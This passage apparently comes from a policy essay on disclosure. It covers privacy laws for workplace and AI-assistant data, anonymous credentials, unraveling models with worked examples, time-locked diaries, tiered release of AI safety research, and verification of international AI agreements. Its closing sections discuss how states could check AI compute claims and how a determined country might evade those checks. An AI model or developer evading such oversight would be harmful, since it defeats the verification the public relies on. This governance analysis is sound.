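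Parts of the polygraph law would suit an optional program for recording work. A similar law could forbid employers to penalize anyone who declined or to use recordings in decisions about pay and promotion, and it could prevent workers from waiving these protections. It could not copy the polygraph law's ban on requesting a test, because a ban on asking workers to be recorded would end the program even for those who wanted to join. It also would not remove the data externality, because the employer could still train AI on the recordings of those who joined.

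A complete don't-use rule would not work for performance monitoring, since employers need some evidence of how well people do their jobs. Legislators could instead protect particular kinds of data that managers usually don't need, such as private messages, health information and signs of emotion. If employers may pay people to be recorded, the law should cap the payment and define the baseline wage, because the wellness cases show that the word "voluntary" leaves much undecided without those rules.

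GINA is a better model for chat histories and assistants' memories. Landlords and employers rarely need them, and few people yet depend on discounts for sharing them, so opposition to a ban should be weaker now than it might be later. Bank records are a harder case because lenders have a legitimate reason to check whether someone can repay. Banning their use could raise interest rates for careful borrowers, or lead lenders to judge people by their neighborhood instead.

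A law that only banned asking for records would be especially weak against AI agents, because an applicant's agent could attach her records to every application unasked. The law would also have to forbid recipients to accept the records, as the polygraph law does with test results. Enforcement could be easier where software screens the applications, because an inspector can give the program the same application with and without the forbidden records and see whether its answer changes, which she cannot do with a manager. This test would miss a program that relied on a close substitute for the records, so she would also have to compare how the program treated people who had shared them and people who had not.

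## Revealing less: threshold proofs, tiered reports and confidential recipients

A ban on using bank records would keep a landlord from checking whether an applicant can pay the rent, the one thing he has good reason to check. A law or technical standard could instead limit what he learns from the records. The applicant would prove that her income is above a set amount and reveal nothing else.

### Proving one fact

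The cryptographer David Chaum proposed anonymous credentials in the 1980s. In *Anonymous credentials* (2026), Matthew Green, also a cryptographer, compares them to the wristbands some clubs give guests after checking their IDs, so that the bartender sees only the wristband. In Chaum's digital version, the user picks a random serial number and the issuer signs it without seeing it. She later shows the signed number to a website, which accepts each number only once. The issuer cannot identify her from the number, even if it works with the website.

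A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about a document without showing the document. Suppose a woman has a digital driver's license with her state's electronic signature. Her phone can prove to a website that the signature is valid and that the birth date on the license is at least 18 years ago. The proof does not reveal the date or her name, and the website's operator cannot tell whether two proofs came from the same person. She can also combine documents, for example to prove that she has a license and a credit score above 700.

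Anonymity makes copied credentials hard to detect. A thief could sell copies of one stolen credential to thousands of minors, and the website could not tell them apart. Designers can limit how often a credential works or tie it to a secure chip in the owner's phone. But Green warns that cheap phones may have weak chips, and that breaking into one phone could undermine the whole system.

Some of this technology is already in use. Green describes Privacy Pass, the most widely deployed system, which Cloudflare and Apple use, in the second part of *Anonymous credentials* (2026). Google is standardizing an anonymous proof of age. ISRG's *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials* describes a nonprofit's experiments with similar proofs during 2025. The EU is working on a Digital Identity Wallet from which websites could request particular facts. Neuhaus, who worked on an earlier EU credential project,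 writes in *Anonymous age verification* (2026) that it failed partly because its software was too large to audit easily. Bellovin adds in *Anonymous age verification* (2026) that people must first give suitable evidence to an identity provider, so somebody still has to check who they are.

### What a fixed mark does to unraveling

Suppose senders scored on the scale from 0 to 100 can prove only that their score is above a fixed mark, and the proof is free. Everyone above the mark shows the proof. Receivers pay those senders the average score above the mark and everyone else the average score below it.

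| Mark | People without the certificate receive | Holders receive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 55 | 50 |
| 50 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| 90 | 45 | 95 | 50 |

If the mark is M, holders receive (100 + M)/2 and the others receive M/2, so holders always receive 50 more. Unraveling goes no further, because people below the mark have nothing to show and people above it cannot show more. With the mark at 50, everyone below it receives 25. Compared with full disclosure, someone with a score of 5 gains 20 and someone with a score of 45 loses 20.

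The certificate hides exact scores, but it can increase the loss from refusing to disclose. Under full disclosure, a person with a score of 20 who refuses on principle loses 20, because receivers assume her score is 0. If the mark is 10, she loses 50 by refusing to show the certificate. For someone with a score of 95, the certificate reduces the loss from refusing from 95 to 50.

The difference stays at 50 only because scores are evenly spread. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) describes how it changes with other distributions. When most scores are near the middle, the difference is usually smallest for a mark there and larger for marks toward either end. For example, if the distribution is a symmetrical triangle peaking at 50, the difference is 33 for a mark of 50 and 44 for a mark of 10. A minimum standard that nearly everyone meets can therefore heavily stigmatize the few who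 fail it.

### When people choose their own mark

Suppose senders can instead prove any mark they like. If everyone above 50 proves only that, they each receive the group's average, 75. Someone with a score of 90 can do better by proving that she scored at least 90, which lowers the average for the rest and restarts the unraveling. Eventually each person proves the highest mark she meets, and receivers learn every score, although the cryptography still hides the underlying documents.

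A receiver can also get the exact score by asking enough questions. Seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, enough to identify any whole-number score from 0 to 100. A standard that specifies the question must therefore also limit how many questions a receiver can ask the same person.

Letting users decide what to reveal does not stop disclosure from becoming mandatory. *zk-X509* (2026) describes a credential whose owner chooses which fields to disclose, such as her country or employer. Websites cannot tell whether a hidden field is blank or filled in, so hiding one is somewhat less suspicious if blank fields are common. But a website's operator can still turn away anyone who hides a particular field. Users may also volunteer more than anyone requires. Peppet described a background-check service that let job applicants add verified drug tests to their records and called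 this "resume enhancement".

The protection therefore comes from fixing the question, such as whether someone is over 18. Green considers it a drawback that Chaum's simple credentials carry so little information, but this helps prevent unraveling, because a 40-year-old can't use an over-18 wristband to prove her age. She could still show her full license, so the law may also need to require the receiver to ignore it.

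Senders have less reason to prove more when the receiver has only a few possible responses. A bar that serves every adult has nothing extra to offer a customer who proves she is 60. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines how such limited choices can prevent full unraveling. If the landlord has only one qualified applicant, proof that she can pay the rent is enough, but if he has 200, he may prefer those who prove higher incomes.

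Unraveling can also stop when full disclosure doesn't benefit the sender. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, studied buyers who can prove how much they would pay. Suppose buyers' values for a product are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and one seller can supply it at no cost. Without disclosure, he charges $50 and half the buyers go without. If a buyer who values it at $30 proves that her value is between $25 and $50, his best price is $25, because everyone in that range will pay it. She gains $5. She doesn't prove that her value is exactly $30, because he would then charge $30.

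If buyers below $25 use similar ranges, each half as wide as the one above, the average gain per buyer rises from $12.50 to about $16.70. But if buyers can only reveal everything or nothing, disclosure never helps them against a single seller and may make all of them worse off. When sellers compete, even all-or-nothing disclosure can help buyers.

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, extended the analysis to other cases in which senders never gain by being fully known, including customers of a monopoly insurer. They found that disclosure could leave customers better or worse off than if they could not disclose, depending on which pattern of disclosure develops. A fixed set of ranges could help customers settle on a pattern that leaves them better off.

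### Records that nobody can hand over

Another approach is to make disclosure impossible. *Creating A Subpoena-Proof Diary* (Miller and Gao, 2001) proposed the encrypted diary mentioned earlier for officials who had stopped keeping one because a court or Congress might demand it.

In Miller and Gao's design, the author encrypts the diary and hides the key behind a calculation that squares a number over and over. She knows the two large prime numbers used to set up the calculation, which give her a shortcut. She uses it once, then throws away the primes and the key. Anyone who wants to open the diary must then do every squaring in order. Using many computers does not help, because each step needs the result of the one before. In their example, the diary stays closed for eight years. An author who waits 30 years can open it in about four hours on a computer of that time, while one who waits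 only ten years needs about nine months.

But she cannot prove that she threw the key away or that she kept no readable copy. If the public suspects she has one, her refusal looks as bad as before. Software that destroyed the key without showing it to her would be more convincing, if outsiders could inspect the software.

Not storing the data is simpler, but how well this protects drivers depends on who decides. A missing record reveals nothing about the driver if the car records nothing for anyone. But if drivers can choose to keep a record, careful ones have a reason to do so, and insurers may become suspicious of those who don't.

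It also matters whether people can prove that they have no record. Dye's result holds only if they can't, and the same is true of the related results that *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes. In the earlier example, a quarter of senders had no record to disclose, and everyone who stayed silent received 33. If that quarter could prove they had no record, they would receive 50, their average score. Informed senders who stayed silent could then no longer be mistaken for them, so full unraveling would follow among the informed senders.

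Deleting data has disadvantages too. A writer whose software keeps no drafts has none to show if someone says AI wrote her book. The disadvantage is smaller for old records of things that change. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models senders whose information differs only in its age. The older an observation is, the less another year changes its value, so even a small certification cost keeps senders with sufficiently old information silent.

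### Four levels of disclosure for AI developers

An AI developer has a weaker claim than an individual to hide a refusal to disclose, because its model could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Even when safety or trade secrets justify withholding details, the public has reason to know that the developer withheld something.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for research that supports safety claims. The table compares them with confidential reports and pooled incident data.

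| Design | Who sees what | Can outsiders tell who declined? | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0: public | Everyone sees the code, tests, overall results and any data the law allows | Yes | Little |
| Level 1: public with redactions | Everyone sees the work without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details | Yes, from a public log | The ability to repeat every test |
| Level 2: controlled access | Vetted outsiders see the sensitive material | Yes, from the log | The ability to check without relying on those outsiders |
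| Level 3: delayed release | Everyone learns now that the material exists, and sees it once the risk has fallen | Yes, from the log | Time to respond |
| Confidential recipient | A government agency or other chosen body sees the report | Only if the recipient names those who reported | The ability to check the recipient's judgment |
| Pooled incident data | The operator sees each report, and everyone sees the totals | Only if the operator names the members | Knowledge of which developer had a problem |

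Under Navaie's proposal, a committee of at least three people, including an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, would approve each restriction. They would record who could misuse the material, how much harm that could do, whether redaction would be enough, which level they chose and when they would reconsider. A public log would list their names and the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could challenge a restriction, and a second committee, with at least half its members new, would review the challenge.

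The log would make it harder to pass off an embarrassing result as a dangerous one, but only for developers that adopted the system. Even those developers could use their own safety teams instead of the outside expert when the expertise is proprietary, though they would still need a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk.

No organization has tested the complete system. Navaie scored eight published papers against the wider research code that includes these levels, and a second person scored three of them. Their scores mostly agreed, so people can apply the code, but this doesn't show that it improves safety. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to levels 1 and 2. It reports overall results but reserves sensitive details for authorized auditors and trusted researchers.

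### Confidential and pooled reports

In California, incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally already go to a confidential recipient. The state can see which developers have filed nothing and ask them why, but the public cannot. Under the federal testing framework, even the participants' names are confidential. An agency could fix this without revealing secrets by publishing who had filed the required summaries and when.

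An agency could also publish a short verdict, such as whether it had found a serious concern, and keep the details private. Like a certificate with a fixed pass mark, the verdict would benefit developers that passed and make the rest look worse. The agency would set the question, so developers could not choose the one that made them look best.

Pooling hides which company had each incident. This is useful because a developer that monitors its models closely may find more incidents than a careless rival. If the public compared companies by their counts, the careful one would look worse and have a reason to stop monitoring so closely.

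California plans to publish anonymized incident summaries from 2027, but removing names may not hide each developer's count when there are so few large developers. Suppose five developers have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6 incidents, and the state publishes only the total, 12. The average is 2.4, so the first three look better if they publish their own numbers. The other two then have nine incidents between them, an average of 4.5, so the developer with three has a reason to publish as well. Once it does, anyone can work out that the last developer had six.

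Pooling therefore protects members only if most of them keep their own numbers private. They could agree to do so, but then customers could not find out which developer had half of all the incidents.

### Checking a claim without seeing the secrets

Governments that sign an agreement on AI would face a similar problem. They might promise to test powerful models before releasing them widely, but none would want to hand over its models, data or code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how others could check such promises for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

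First, a country would declare what its chips had done, preferably in a form that protected its secrets. A small group of computers that both sides had secured would then rerun part of the declared work to check whether the results matched. It could also run the agreed safety tests on the model. Power meters and other sensors would show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing the data center had done. The other country could learn whether the claims were true without receiving the model, but it would also need some way, such as intelligence work, to look for hidden data centers.

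Baker and colleagues describe six ways to support these checks. Some chips already have useful security features, but these are not yet secure enough for this purpose. Whistleblower programs, national intelligence and staff interviews need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work. The other two methods are sensors that measure chips' activity and devices that intercept data passing between chips. Both still need considerable development. Until then, a determined country could probably evade the technical checks.

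Even a perfect check can only test what the agreement specifies. It might confirm that a model scored below a limit on a weapons test, but experts would still have to decide whether that limit was safe.

If a country refused a check, others could presume that it had broken the rules, as Baker and colleagues note can happen in nuclear non-proliferation. Privacy technology can make this presumption fairer, because a country has less reason to refuse to protect its secrets when the check exposes little. But a country that doubts the equipment still has an honest reason to refuse, and much of that equipment is still unbuilt or untested.
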